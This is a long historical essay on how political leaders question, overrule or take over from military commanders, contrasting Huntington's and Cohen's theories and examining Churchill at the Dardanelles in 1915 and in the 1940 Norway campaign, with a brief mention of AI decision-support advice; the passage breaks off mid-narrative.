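# Civilian overreach in war: Hitler, Johnson, Churchill and the contesting of AI military advice

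## What it means for a leader to question, overrule or replace commanders

In most modern states, political leaders decide whether to go to war, and professional officers plan and fight it. Leaders rely on the officers for advice and give them aims, resources and permission to act. Scholars call this arrangement civil-military relations, and one of their oldest disputes is about what leaders should do when they doubt the advice. Adolf Hitler, who forbade his armies to retreat in Russia, and Lyndon Johnson, who chose bombing targets in North Vietnam from Washington, are the usual examples of leaders who should have listened. Both sides cite Winston Churchill. Critics blame him for the failed attack on the Dardanelles in 1915 and for much of the confusion in Norway in 1940, while admirers treat his later handling of his generals as the model to copy.

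"Interference", the usual word for what these men did, covers very different acts. Suppose a general asks to pull two divisions out of a river town before the enemy surrounds it. The prime minister asks how many days of ammunition the divisions have, how the staff knows that the enemy can cut the road behind them, and what would happen if only one division left. This is *probing*, which means questioning commanders closely about their assumptions, evidence and alternatives without taking the decision from them. The general may then choose to revise the plan. If the prime minister listens to the answers and then orders both divisions to stay, that is an *override*, a decision to act against the advice or request of the responsible commanders. If the prime minister then telephones every morning to decide which battalion guards which bridge, that is *detailed control*, in which a leader regularly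 makes decisions normally left to commanders.

A leader can do any of these without the others. The prime minister could order the town held without asking any questions, or could control details without overriding anyone, for instance by choosing bombing targets from a list the air force drew up. Overrides include forbidding a retreat, ordering an attack that the commanders think hopeless, and refusing them troops they have asked for.

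Dismissing a general is a separate power from questioning or overruling one. It is also the least disputed, since even firm believers in military autonomy accept that a leader may dismiss a commander who fails. It is more disputed for a leader to then take the command himself, as Hitler did with the German army in December 1941.

### Aims, strategy, campaigns and single actions

It also matters what level of decision the leader intervenes in. The question of aims is whether the country should go on fighting for the province around that river town. Strategy covers whether to send this year's reserves there or to another front, and the conduct of a campaign covers how the army should defend the river over the next month. A decision about a single action might be whether to blow up one bridge tonight. American army instructors use a similar division into strategic, operational and tactical levels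 in *Levels of War*, though they concede in the companion text *Distinctions Between the Levels of War* that nobody can draw a precise line between them. The operational level entered US Army doctrine only in 1982. LeFever (2020) argues in *Levels of Failure* that the army devised the scheme to tie tactics to military strategy, and that it explains poorly how tactics relate to national policy.

Staff colleges do not teach whether a province is worth twenty thousand lives, and officers have no special standing on that question. Their advantage grows quickly in lower-level decisions, because they know the roads, the fuel and the state of the troops, while the leader is often working from yesterday's report. But the leader's responsibility does not shrink at the same rate, because small military decisions can have large political consequences.

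During the Second World War, Churchill presided over the decision on whether to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots, which would make the ships in a convoy safer but exclude those that could not keep up. Cohen (2002), in *Supreme Command in the 21st Century*, treats this as a political choice, because Britain's survival depended on the cargoes and somebody had to decide what risk was acceptable. Before the Normandy landings, Churchill also insisted that the bombing of French railways kill fewer than 10,000 French civilians. Airmen could choose which marshalling yards to hit, but it was not for them to decide how many allied civilians Britain could decently kill in doing so. Staff officers then reported the dead through May 1944 against a "Credit Balance Remaining" (Cohen, 2014).

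### Huntington's objective control

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington made the classic case for keeping leaders out of operational decisions. He was trying to solve the problem that Feaver describes in *The Civil-military Problematique* of how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Huntington's answer was *objective control*, in which politicians set the aims of war and leave its conduct to a professional, apolitical officer corps.

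Huntington argues mostly from competence. Atkinson (2015), in *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders*, reduces his argument to two syllogisms that share the premise that the less competent should defer to the more competent. Politicians should defer to officers on military means, which officers know more about, and officers should defer to politicians on the ends of the state, which politicians know more about. Huntington thought the standards of military efficiency fairly objective and those of political wisdom highly subjective, so he wanted officers simply to accept the statesman's political judgment as superior. His position also includes a bargain, described in Classics of Strategy's review of *The Soldier and the State*. Civilians grant the officer corps autonomy in its own field, and in exchange the corps stays out of politics and serves whichever government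 is legitimate.

Huntington's book caused an uproar at first, partly because he admired the Prussian army, but it later became close to orthodoxy. Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, cites a former commandant of the US Army War College who wrote that American soldiers grow up with Huntington's logic from their time as junior lieutenants. Brooks also writes that the model needs a visible line between political and military activity. Advice can then be an exchange in which civilians give officers objectives and officers return options that leave out politics.

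Huntington predicted that when politicians make officers defer to them on military matters, the army fights worse and risks defeat. He even allowed officers to disobey an order that is "militarily absurd" and has no political implications. His example was Hitler deciding, late in the Second World War, whether individual battalions should advance or retreat. He did not give officers similar permission to resist bad aims. Atkinson reads him as believing that the generals who opposed Hitler politically had put private judgment above professional duty.

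The battalion example is an easy one, however, and its verdict depends mostly on the condition about political implications. A leader who forbids an army to leave a city can nearly always name a political reason, such as the effect on allies or on morale at home, and by Huntington's rule the leader is the better judge of whether that reason is good enough. Objective control therefore clearly rules out detailed control of battalions, but it gives much less guidance on overrides that affect whole armies and campaigns, which are the ones historians argue about.

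### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies who had been Huntington's student at Harvard, wrote the best-known attack on this position in *Supreme Command* (2002). He calls it the "normal" theory and compares it to surgery, where a patient may choose the surgeon and decide whether to have the operation but should not pick the scalpel. He objects that the great war leaders of democracies repeatedly intervened in how their commanders fought, and won partly because they did.

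Cohen studied four such leaders. Abraham Lincoln, president in the American Civil War, took advice from junior and retired officers, sent a trusted agent, Charles Dana, to report on the armies, and sent his generals many questions and suggestions. Georges Clemenceau, who became French premier in November 1917 at 76, spent about a day a week at the front. Churchill, as prime minister from 1940, constantly sent enquiries about every part of the war effort. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, made his commanders turn an underground force into a conventional army during the 1948 war.

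Cohen calls what these leaders had in common the *unequal dialogue*. In the definition that Parker (2002) quotes from the book in *Fighting Men*, it is a dialogue because both sides stated their views bluntly, sometimes offensively and more than once, and unequal because nobody doubted that the civilian had the final word. Cohen gives three reasons for it, which have little to do with politicians being clever. First, war is political at every level, so no military detail can safely be treated as purely technical. Second, generals disagree with one another and someone has to choose, as when Clemenceau had to arbitrate between his two most senior soldiers, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain, over how to fight on the defensive. Third, peacetime armies often promote people who turn out to be unfit for high command in war, and a leader can discover this only by arguing with them.

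Cohen writes that these four leaders nagged, bullied and harassed their subordinates but rarely gave them direct orders or overruled them. Churchill's maxim was "It is always right to probe." In a 2002 interview with PBS NewsHour, Cohen said that none of the four really dictated to the military, so those who have taken their example as a licence to dictate read it too hastily.

Churchill's questions about an invasion exercise show what he meant by probing. The exercise, VICTOR, was held by the British army in January 1941 and assumed that the Germans had landed five divisions in Norfolk against heavy opposition and had them all in action within 48 hours. Churchill wrote to ask how many ships had carried them, what losses the umpires had assigned, and which fighters had covered the beaches. He also asked the same officers to plan an identical British landing in France. General Alan Brooke,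 who had run the exercise, replied that a tenth of the force had been lost in the crossing and another 5 to 10 per cent on landing, and that the rest had lived partly on captured petrol and food. Churchill then asked why the Germans had flown 1,500 fighter sorties on the last two days and the British only 432, when the Germans had farther to fly. The letters continued until mid-May.

Churchill's larger aim in questioning the exercise was to send tanks to the Middle East. The Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were debating whether Britain could spare them, and a gloomy estimate of the invasion threat was a reason to keep them at home. Several advisers, including the head of the army, Sir John Dill, opposed sending them. The convoy sailed, lost one ship and delivered about 250 tanks. Brooke, who had stood up to Churchill's questioning, later replaced Dill as head of the army.

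Cohen treats this as probing at its best, and he is probably right. But Churchill sent the tanks against the advice of the army's own chief, which comes close to overruling him. Hastings Ismay, secretary to the Chiefs of Staff, maintained that Churchill never overruled his military advisers on a "purely military question", and Parker repeats the claim. It is true only if sending the tanks was not a purely military question, and that qualifier can be stretched as easily as Huntington's.

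Cohen's view of overrides is nearly the opposite of Huntington's. He expects an occasional override after hard argument to do little harm, and thinks it may rescue a bad plan. The danger he sees is leaders who do not question their commanders. Cohen claims that the military failures of modern democracies came from too little civilian involvement, and cites as proof Johnson, who picked targets in North Vietnam but never questioned the assumptions behind the ground war in the South. On this view, a leader can control military operations in detail and still fail to probe the thinking behind them.

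Critics complain that Cohen picked only successful leaders, but his theory is also hard to test because it depends on prudence. According to a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, Cohen holds that it is almost always folly for a politician to dictate military action, but that every military matter must stay open to civilian oversight, with leaders using prudence to decide when to step in. The same reviewer recalls that in 2003 Cohen saw the unequal dialogue at work in the planning of the Iraq invasion, in which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pushed the generals towards a smaller and faster force. Two years later Cohen admitted that he had had no idea how incompetent the occupation would be. Defenders can reply that Rumsfeld asked the wrong questions, and perhaps he did, but the theory doesn't predict much if its supporters can decide afterwards which questions were right.

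Another reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books concludes more bluntly from Cohen's own cases that getting a decision right matters more than whether a soldier or a civilian makes it. This standard is hard to fault for judging past decisions, but it is little help to a leader who must choose between a general's plan and their own doubts before knowing which is right.

Later work suggests that neither camp is entirely right. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, examined George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq when key commanders were recommending against it. There would have been no reinforcement if Bush had deferred to them. But Feaver thinks the generals might have revolted and destroyed political support for the policy at home if Bush had imposed it in the way that strict believers in civilian supremacy advise. Feaver had worked on Bush's National Security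 Council staff, so this is partly an insider's verdict, but it identifies a risk that both theories tend to overlook, that a militarily correct override can still fail because the people who must carry it out will not support it.

### Which civilians, and which question

"Civilian" is a loose word for the leaders in these disputes, because it describes their office and not their military experience. Churchill had been a cavalry officer and Hitler a corporal, whereas Lincoln had served only briefly and never seen combat. Their offices differed even more. In 1915 Churchill was First Lord of the Admiralty, a departmental minister who needed his colleagues' consent for any major decision. Johnson was an elected president who had constitutional command of the armed forces and answered to voters. Hitler was a dictator, and after he made himself commander-in-chief of the army, he no longer had a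 professional soldier at its head to overrule, only his staff and the generals in the field.

The four leaders in Cohen's book could all lose power by constitutional means, and people could argue with them. Parker criticizes the book for leaving out the democracies' enemies, whose leaders might also have had some version of this dialogue with their generals. Stalin is the obvious case to examine.

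For each of these leaders, a historian needs to establish what the commanders actually advised and whether the leader questioned them, overruled them or took over their work, before asking whether the override caused the defeat. The advice needs checking because generals often disagreed or changed their stories later. Even when a defeat followed an override, the army might have lost anyway.

The question has become practical again because some military advice now comes from AI decision-support systems, software that analyses data and offers people assessments, targets or courses of action. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), Huntington wrote that technology was making the management of violence more complex and that deterrence required new methods of civilian control. He assumed that the expert was an officer with a professional code and a career to lose. A leader who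 doubts a program's recommendation can accept, question or reject it, just as with a general's advice, and people arguing about which to do cite the stories of Hitler, Johnson and Churchill.

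## 1915: Churchill and the Dardanelles

The Dardanelles is the narrow strait in north-west Turkey that leads from the Aegean to the Sea of Marmara and so to Constantinople, then the Ottoman capital. The Ottoman Empire had joined Germany in the First World War the previous autumn, and with the strait closed, Russia could not export grain or import munitions through it. British ministers hoped that a fleet off Constantinople would bring down the Ottoman government, or at least drive it back into Asia, and that the neutral Balkan states would then join the Allies. *The First Report of the Dardanelles Commission and the Miswriting of History* (Brucker, 1995) traces these hopes in the minutes of the ministers' meetings. The ministers tried first with ships, in February and March 1915, and then with an army, from April, but both attempts failed. Churchill, the minister responsible for the navy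 as First Lord of the Admiralty, lost his post, and many people still believe that he sent the fleet in against the advice of his admirals.

### From a telegram to a landing

According to Aspinall-Oglander (1929), in the official *History of the Great War*, the War Office and the Admiralty understood from the outset that taking the Dardanelles would be mainly work for soldiers. The War Council, a committee of ministers and service advisers that discussed strategy, put the idea aside in November 1914 for lack of troops. At the start of January, the Russians, hard pressed in the Caucasus, asked for a demonstration against the Turks elsewhere. Lord Kitchener, the field marshal whom Prime Minister Herbert Asquith had made Secretary of State for War, passed the request to Churchill. Kitchener remarked that "we have no troops to land anywhere" and wondered whether a naval demonstration at the Dardanelles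 would help, according to The Strategist's *The strategic case for Gallipoli*.

Admiral Lord Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, wanted a larger operation. He proposed an immediate joint attack by 100,000 soldiers, three-quarters of them from the Western Front, with Greek and Bulgarian help and only old battleships at risk. The history blog post *January 3rd, 1915* (2015) notes that only the old battleships were available. Churchill took up that part of the plan. On 3 January he telegraphed Vice-Admiral Sackville Carden, who commanded the squadron off the strait, to ask whether he considered "the forcing of the Dardanelles by ships alone" practicable. According to the copy at the Churchill Archives Centre, he added that the importance of the result would justify severe loss.

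In his reply of 5 January, also at the Churchill Archives Centre, Carden said that ships could not rush the Dardanelles but that a large number of them might force the strait through extended operations. Churchill asked for details, and on 11 January Carden sent a plan in four stages. The fleet would destroy the forts at the entrance, then the defences inside the strait, then the forts at the Narrows, and then clear the minefield and steam into the Sea of Marmara. Carden expected this to take about a month, according to the Churchill Archives Centre.

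Churchill put the plan to the War Council on 13 January. The historian Robin Prior, writing in the London Review of Books, thinks the Council approved it after only cursory discussion. The Council told the Admiralty to prepare a naval expedition "to bombard and take the Gallipoli Peninsula, with Constantinople as its objective". Some later mocked this wording because ships cannot take a peninsula. Asquith maintained that this was only an instruction to prepare, and that the Council made the real decision on 28 January, after the Admiralty had worked on the plan for a fortnight.

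The bombardment began on 19 February and the outer forts soon fell, though marines with explosives did more damage than the ships' guns. Progress stopped inside the strait. Carden fell ill, and Vice-Admiral John de Robeck took over on 17 March.

The next day de Robeck sent sixteen British and French capital ships into the strait and kept two more battleships back to protect the minesweepers after dark. The ships were to silence the forts from long range so that trawlers could sweep a channel 900 yards wide. At about two o'clock the French battleship *Bouvet* blew up and capsized within minutes, drowning more than 600 men. Mines then crippled the battlecruiser *Inflexible* and sank the battleships *Irresistible* and *Ocean*. Gunfire had already disabled two more French ships, *Gaulois* and *Suffren*. In all, three ships were sunk and three put out of action, a third of the force. The mines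 were in water that the sweepers had reported clear that morning, and the main minefield was still in place.

De Robeck declined to try again. On 23 March he and General Sir Ian Hamilton, who commanded the troops assembling nearby, decided on a landing instead. Churchill wanted the ships to renew the attack, but Fisher would not press an admiral on the spot who no longer believed in it, and no such order was sent.

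British, French, Australian and New Zealand troops landed on 25 April at the southern tip of the peninsula and about halfway up its western coast. Ottoman defenders held the high ground above them with machine guns and modern rifles, and the front hardly moved. A second big attack in August also failed, and the last troops left in January 1916. Brucker gives the usual estimate of about 250,000 British, French and Dominion casualties, and Beaumont, in *A new war every week*, puts the deaths on both sides at perhaps 130,000. The naval attack caused very few of these casualties. Churchill counted 350 in the Royal Navy and Royal Marines up to 23 March, excluding French losses.

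### What the admirals told Churchill

Churchill discussed Carden's proposal with an informal "War Group" of five officers: Fisher; Vice-Admiral Sir Henry Oliver, chief of the Admiralty War Staff; Admirals Sir Arthur Wilson and Sir Henry Jackson; and Commodore Charles de Bartolomé, Churchill's naval secretary. Nobody took minutes, so historians rely on what the officers told an official inquiry, the Dardanelles Commission, in the autumn of 1916. By then they all knew that the plan had failed and had good reason to disown it. As prime minister in the Second World War, Churchill argued with the service chiefs in formal meetings with minutes.

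Bell (2017) reviewed this testimony and found that the witnesses did surprisingly little to disown the decision. Oliver accepted responsibility for it and recalled that the whole group had agreed. Bartolomé would have preferred a joint operation but favoured a gradual bombardment by ships, provided that the navy could call it off. Wilson described himself as "moderately adverse", mostly because he wanted the ships for an assault on the German or Belgian coast. He had thought success possible and the risk small, "provided we were prepared to leave off".

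Jackson left the fullest written record. In a memorandum of 5 January he warned that a fleet trying to rush the strait would probably suffer heavy losses, and that the surviving ships might be cut off in the Sea of Marmara, short of fuel and ammunition and unable to make the Ottomans surrender. Ten days later he recommended Carden's plan for a gradual attack. In 1916 he insisted that he had always opposed an attack without an army and had never given anyone reason to think otherwise, but questioning showed that he was conflating the rush with the gradual attack. Oliver, who had worked in the next room, testified that Jackson had supported Carden's plan.

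Jackson finished a third memorandum on 15 February 1915, which Churchill described to the House of Commons in March 1917 (Hansard). It ran to four printed pages on the range of every gun and the order in which to attack the forts, and ended with a sentence on the importance of having strong landing forces at hand. Churchill called this a "guarding sentence" and thought it a little out of keeping with the rest. On 11 March 1915, when concealed howitzers were holding up the ships, Jackson wrote that the time had come to use the troops, the need for which he had raised in that sentence.

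Fisher's view is much harder to establish, partly because he and Churchill had agreed their evidence in advance. He told the Commission that he alone had stood out against the plan, but that he had wanted the ships for an offensive in the Baltic and had not objected to trying the experiment. He had "more or less left it alone". Bartolomé and Jackson remembered having the impression that he disliked the idea, but nobody in the group could say definitely what his view had been. Since Fisher was protecting Churchill, his evidence should carry less weight. His scheme of 3 January is better evidence, because he put it forward before anything had gone wrong. It suggests that he thought a good plan needed soldiers, but it does not show that he told Churchill ships alone would fail.

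Fisher also kept changing his mind. In mid-March the Admiralty decoded a German message suggesting that the Turks were running short of ammunition, and Stafford (1998), in *Churchill And The Secret Service*, writes that it "transformed" the sceptical Fisher into a supporter of the attack. At one point he even applied to go out and command it. In a letter that Dockter (2017) dates to 5 April, he told Churchill: "Damn the Dardanelles! They will be our grave!" The naval attack had failed more than two weeks earlier, though critics of Churchill like to quote the letter as a warning.

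### A narrow question and a silent meeting

The admirals mostly did agree to something, but it was less than their agreement later seemed to cover. This began with Churchill's telegram to Carden, which ruled out troops, accepted severe losses in advance, and asked whether opening the strait was practicable on those terms, rather than how best to open it. Carden testified that he took the telegram as an inquiry and that it had not constrained his judgment. He also testified that he believed Churchill wanted the operation carried out if it possibly could be.

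His answer, that ships "might" force the strait slowly and in large numbers, was cautious. After another telegram it became a plan with stages and a timetable. The officers in London were then commenting on a scheme drawn up by the man on the spot and, like him, did not have to answer the broader question. In Churchill's defence, Bell notes that his advisers had rejected several of his ideas in the first months of the war, so he had some reason to expect a plain no if they objected.

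Prior writes that nobody told the War Council on 13 January that the naval advisers were ambivalent. Wilson and Bartolomé had agreed to an attack that the navy could break off. Kitchener also assured the Council that Britain could abandon the attack without loss if it went badly, which helped to win approval. After 18 March he decided that Britain's standing in the East could not survive a withdrawal. This removed the condition on which several people had agreed to the attack, but nobody asked whether they still supported it.

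Fisher told Asquith and Churchill on the morning of 28 January that he opposed the operation. The problem at that day's meeting was that he did not give the Council his reasons. Kitchener set about persuading him, and Churchill spoke to him privately between the day's two sittings. That evening ministers heard that Fisher had agreed to undertake the operation, and he later confirmed that he had agreed unreservedly.

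Fisher explained his silence by telling the Commission that experts at the Council opened their mouths only when told to, according to a 1917 press summary in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The ministers had understood the arrangement differently, and several had taken silence for assent. Lord Haldane, then Lord Chancellor, would have expected Fisher to state any objections he had. Lord Crewe, another minister, thought that the politicians had talked too much and the experts too little. Asquith told the Commons that advisers were there only to give advice, and that he had never known them reluctant to give it.

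Churchill replied that no one had concealed anything. He, Asquith, Kitchener and Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister who sat on the Council, all knew that Fisher was opposed, and David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought the objection had since been met. This is a fair answer to the charge that Churchill hid Fisher's views on 28 January. But because the ministers thought they knew why Fisher was opposed, they never asked him what he thought would happen to the ships. Asquith believed that Fisher simply preferred the Baltic, and admitted that he would have pressed him if the objection had been technical.

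Churchill's best argument, made at length in the Commons, was that he had relied on the experts' plans, not their opinions. An engineer who says a river might be dammed has given an opinion, but if he draws up specifications and other engineers approve them, he has committed himself. Carden, Oliver and Jackson had all written detailed papers. The French naval ministry had called the scheme *prudent et prévoyant* (prudent and far-sighted). Churchill asked what sort of admirals would write orders for an operation they thought hopeless and then say nothing.

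This is a strong defence against the charge of overruling them, but weaker evidence that the operation was wise. An officer told to plan an attack with ships will produce a detailed plan even if he has not judged that ships are the right tool or that the odds are good.

### Which decisions were Churchill's

Churchill chose the question, championed the plan and persuaded Fisher to accept it. In his 1923 account, serialised in a newspaper that Papers Past preserves, he denied having made the plan, but wrote that when others weakened without giving new reasons he "held them strongly to their previous decisions". That describes pressure, and it assumes that the earlier decisions were still good ones, when losing a third of the force in an afternoon was surely a new reason to reconsider them.

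But Churchill did not get his way once an admiral actually refused. De Robeck's refusal in March stood. In May, with the army stuck, de Robeck asked London whether he should try again with ships. *Extracts from the diary of Maurice Hankey*, who was secretary to the Council, describes what followed. Churchill wanted to send a private telegram that Fisher thought would leave de Robeck free to attack. Fisher refused to agree, there was "a terrible row", and Asquith promised that there would be no separate naval attack unless Fisher agreed. Fisher resigned a few days later anyway, and his resignation forced Churchill out of the Admiralty.

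Kitchener controlled the troops. On 16 February ministers decided to send the 29th Division, the best one available, to the eastern Mediterranean. Four days later Kitchener stopped it, fearing a German attack in France, and he did not release it until 10 March, although Asquith had urged him to let it go. After the naval attack failed, Kitchener, with much coaxing from Churchill, committed the army to taking the peninsula. In January he had estimated that this would need 150,000 men. The force that sailed had about 75,000, and Prior finds no sign that anyone asked him why half the number would now be enough. He is unlikely to have had much help with the figures, since he acted as his own chief of staff and, according to the International Churchill Society's summary of the evidence, never discussed the plan with the General Staff.

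The War Council, which Asquith chaired, did not meet between 19 March and 14 May, while a naval experiment turned into a land campaign. In his defence, Asquith said that the Cabinet had met thirteen times in that period and had discussed the Dardanelles at eleven of those meetings. He thought it would have been "in the highest degree presumptuous" for laymen to overrule Kitchener on a military question.

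Kitchener was a minister, but his civilian colleagues deferred to him as a soldier. They let him decide the size and timing of the force, much as Huntington would later recommend, and those decisions led to the most deaths. The commanders on the spot decided where to land and how to fight, and the Commission later found Hamilton too optimistic and too slow to demand reinforcements.

### The Dardanelles Commission

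Parliament set up the Commission in 1916. It examined 35 witnesses before issuing its first report, on the origins of the campaign, early in 1917. The commissioners accepted much of Churchill's account. They wrote that the naval staff had undoubtedly agreed to the scheme, though their concurrence was "not apparently very cordial". But they criticised him for pressing the scheme on the government on the strength of "a certain amount of half-hearted and hesitating expert opinion".

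The commissioners blamed ministers as well as advisers for the silence. Fisher and Wilson should have spoken up at the Council. Churchill had a duty to put his advisers' views before it, and if he did not, Asquith, and after him the other ministers, should have insisted on hearing them clearly, according to a press summary in Papers Past. Another summary, held by the National Library of New Zealand, reports the commissioners' view that the government would very probably have dropped the project if Kitchener and Fisher had objected on technical grounds. This seems right, since Churchill himself told the Commons that the Admiralty could not have moved without Fisher's consent, though he added that the Council might then have chosen to replace the Board of Admiralty.

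Not every commissioner blamed the advisers. Andrew Fisher, a former prime minister of Australia, and Sir Thomas Mackenzie of New Zealand held that an adviser should give his opinion to his minister, and to the Council only through him, unless the Council asked for it. On this view the admirals had behaved correctly, and only Churchill had a duty to report their doubts. Walter Roch, a Member of Parliament, complained in a separate memorandum, now at the Churchill Archives Centre, that Churchill had given his naval advisers' opinions too little weight.

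Churchill pointed out that the commissioners blamed him for over-persuading the naval experts but also blamed the government for not overruling its military expert, Kitchener, when he said he had no troops to spare. He told the Commons that their principle was "that you must always overrule an expert when he is wrong". The remark was a joke, but the objection was serious, because the commissioners were judging the War Council's decisions with knowledge of the outcome that the Council had lacked.

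There are other reasons to read the report carefully. Kitchener drowned in June 1916 and could not answer it. The government censored parts of it and did not publish the evidence, so readers in 1917 could not check the quotations against their context. Brucker complains that historians have gone on using the quotations as if they were complete. Omissions could make an expert seem more opposed to the plan, or more in favour of it, than he was. Churchill gave the Commons an example of the first. The commissioners quoted Bartolomé as agreeing only on the understanding that there would be no "forcing" of the Dardanelles, which sounds like opposition to the whole plan. They left out his next answer, in which he explained that by forcing he meant a deliberate rush.

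### Did he override the navy, and could the plan have worked?

Bell concludes that the Admiralty had reached a genuine consensus in the first two weeks of January 1915. Tom Curran, in *The Grand Deception* (2016), argued that Fisher, Jackson and the other naval experts had firmly opposed an attack by ships alone, and that Churchill deceived his colleagues about this. *Churchill's Silver Bullet*, in the Sydney Review of Books, finds Curran's case convincing. Bell is more persuasive on the testimony. Fisher's evidence is tainted, but Oliver had nothing obvious to gain in 1916 by claiming a share in a notorious failure, and Jackson had endorsed Carden's plan in writing. Six or seven men agreed to a gradual attack that the navy could abandon, though most of them would have preferred to have an army with them.

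Nicholas Lambert's *The War Lords and the Gallipoli Disaster* (2021) places the responsibility higher, with Asquith and his senior advisers. According to the publisher's summary at Schweitzer Online, they ordered the attacks "in defiance of most professional military opinion" because the price of wheat was rising fast and they feared the consequences at home. This conflicts with Bell's account less than it appears to, since most soldiers and sailors did think that forcing the strait required an army, and the War Group still agreed to try without one. But if Lambert is right about the motive, the decision to gamble was political.

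Churchill did not override his advisers on the naval attack. He pushed them hard, and they either gave way or had been close to agreeing all along. But the probing was poor. Somebody needed to ask how unarmoured trawlers would sweep mines while howitzers fired at them from behind the hills.

Prior argues that this flaw made the plan unworkable. The fleet could not get close to the forts until the trawlers had cleared the mines, and the trawlers could not work under fire from the mobile howitzers. The ships could not hit the howitzers, because naval guns fire on a flat trajectory and the howitzers sat behind high ground. Landing parties might have dealt with them, but by March there were too many Turkish troops ashore for a few marines to overcome.

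Churchill always believed that the fleet had come close to breaking through. He told the Commons in 1917 that history would show how few shells the forts had left on the night of 18 March. Stafford calls the estimate of a shortage over-optimistic, and the mines would have remained even if the forts had been short of shells.

Prior also doubts that getting through would have achieved much. He sees no reason to think the Ottoman government would have surrendered to a few ships, and points out that the Western Allies had few weapons to send Russia in 1915. His view that the Balkan states would not have combined is more speculative, since Churchill could point out that attitudes in Bulgaria and Greece had really softened while the bombardment was going well. But Jackson had raised the central difficulty on 5 January. A fleet in the Sea of Marmara would need coal and shells, its supply ships had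 no armour, and without soldiers to hold the shores, the Turks could bring guns back to the strait behind it.

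## 1940: Churchill and the Norway campaign

Churchill returned to the Admiralty as First Lord in September 1939, on the day Britain declared war on Germany. German steelworks relied on Swedish iron ore. In winter, when the northern Baltic froze, much of this ore went by rail to Narvik, an ice-free port in Arctic Norway, and then by ship down the Norwegian coast. In late 1939 the Allies began looking for ways to stop the ore and help Finland against a Soviet invasion, according to Grounded Curiosity's *Book Review*. By April 1940 they planned for the navy to mine the waters of neutral Norway and for troops to land at Narvik, Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger if Germany reacted.

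The navy laid the mines early on 8 April, but a German invasion fleet was already at sea. The next day German troops took all four ports and Oslo. The Allies then landed near Narvik and on either side of Trondheim. They left central Norway in early May, captured Narvik on 28 May, and gave it up in June because France was collapsing.

Churchill had more influence than formal power. As First Lord he ran the navy with Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord. From 4 April he also chaired the Military Coordination Committee, four ministers who reviewed strategy for the War Cabinet with the Chiefs of Staff in attendance. He could not give orders to the army or the air force, and the War Cabinet under Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, made or approved every major decision. But none of the other three ministers on the committee knew nearly as much about war, and he tended to dominate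 the discussion. He soon asked Chamberlain to take the chair for important business. Later in April he complained to Chamberlain that six Chiefs of Staff (counting their new deputies), three ministers and General Ismay all had a voice in the operations, but nobody except the prime minister was responsible for military policy.

### Orders past the fleet commander

On 7 April British aircraft sighted German warships heading north, and Admiral Sir Charles Forbes took the Home Fleet to sea to find them. Four more cruisers were in the Forth, carrying four battalions bound for Bergen and Stavanger. Shortly after midday on 8 April the Admiralty told Forbes that it was putting these soldiers ashore so that the cruisers could join him. Pound issued the order. Nobody had consulted Forbes, who already had more ships than the Germans, and the decision seems to have surprised Chamberlain. In the rush,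 the soldiers left equipment on board that would take five days to replace.

T. K. Derry, the British official historian of the campaign, writes in *9th April* that this wasted the best chance of restoring the position on land, for a decisive sea battle that never took place. He may be too hopeful about the soldiers, who had no artillery, tanks or transport because they had expected to land in friendly ports. Still, the Germans landed only about 900 men at Bergen and were never so weak there again. Derry attributes the decision to the Admiralty without separating Churchill's part from Pound's. A professional sailor signed the order, so the decision is a poor example of a civilian overruling the experts, though the two men in London clearly bypassed the admiral at sea.

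That same morning the Admiralty had ordered the eight destroyers at the new minefield near Narvik to leave it and join a battlecruiser farther out. That evening ten German destroyers carrying 2,000 soldiers passed through the water the British ships had left.

In *The Campaign in Retrospect*, Derry counts four further cases in four days in which the Admiralty intervened in naval operations. It rearranged Forbes's line of cruisers on the night of 8 April. It let a captain take his destroyers up to Narvik without waiting for reinforcements, and later specified which cruiser should go in on a second attempt. It also cancelled an attack on Bergen, which was probably the most damaging of the four interventions. Forbes had sent four cruisers and seven destroyers towards the port on 9 April. Aircraft then reported two German cruisers there, and Vice-Admiral Geoffrey Layton, who commanded the force,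 began to think the attack too dangerous for his destroyers. The Admiralty called it off before he had to decide, because Pound thought the risk excessive and Churchill agreed. The Germans in Bergen could not yet work the captured shore batteries and were ready to flee into the hills.

The Admiralty sometimes had good reason to intervene. It received intelligence that a fleet at sea did not have, and a flagship keeping radio silence could not pass new orders to its own ships. But Derry finds no sign that any of the four orders produced a better result than the commanders would have achieved alone. The Admiralty was also slower to pass on information than to send orders. At about midday on 8 April a Polish submarine sank a German transport, and the survivors told the Norwegians they had been heading for Bergen. The Admiralty knew of the sinking by early afternoon but did not tell Forbes until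 10.55 that night. Churchill later conceded that the Admiralty had "kept too close a control" over Forbes and should only have sent him information. Benbow (2025) similarly argues that the Admiralty wanted closer control of distant commanders than was feasible or wise.

### Narvik or Trondheim

Early on 9 April, the Chiefs of Staff wanted to retake Bergen and Trondheim because they believed the Germans had not reached Narvik. By evening the news from Narvik was worse. Churchill advised the Coordination Committee against any attack on Trondheim. General Sir Edmund Ironside, the head of the army, agreed, and the committee chose Narvik instead.

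The decision to concentrate on Narvik did not last long, because Trondheim was the old Norwegian capital and controlled the only road and railway to the north. On 12 April the Norwegian government asked for Trondheim's recapture, and the Foreign Office and the French pressed for it too. On the morning of the 13th the Chiefs still insisted that nothing should weaken the force bound for Narvik. Later that day the battleship *Warspite* and her destroyers destroyed the remaining German warships at Narvik, and ministers began to assume that the town's capture was all but certain. That night the committee provisionally agreed to send the 146th Brigade, half of the British force on its way to Narvik, to the small port of Namsos, north of Trondheim, as the naval staff had been urging since the 11th. The Chiefs considered the move again on the 14th and the order went out, reaching the convoy about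 130 miles from its destination.

The brigade's men were Territorials, part-time volunteers with at most seven months' continuous training. They landed with three kitbags of clothing each and no vehicles, and Derry quotes an observer who called them "mechanised to immobility". Some of their stores had gone on to Narvik and had to be brought back. London also sent French mountain troops intended for Narvik to Namsos instead, which left the general at Narvik with one brigade.

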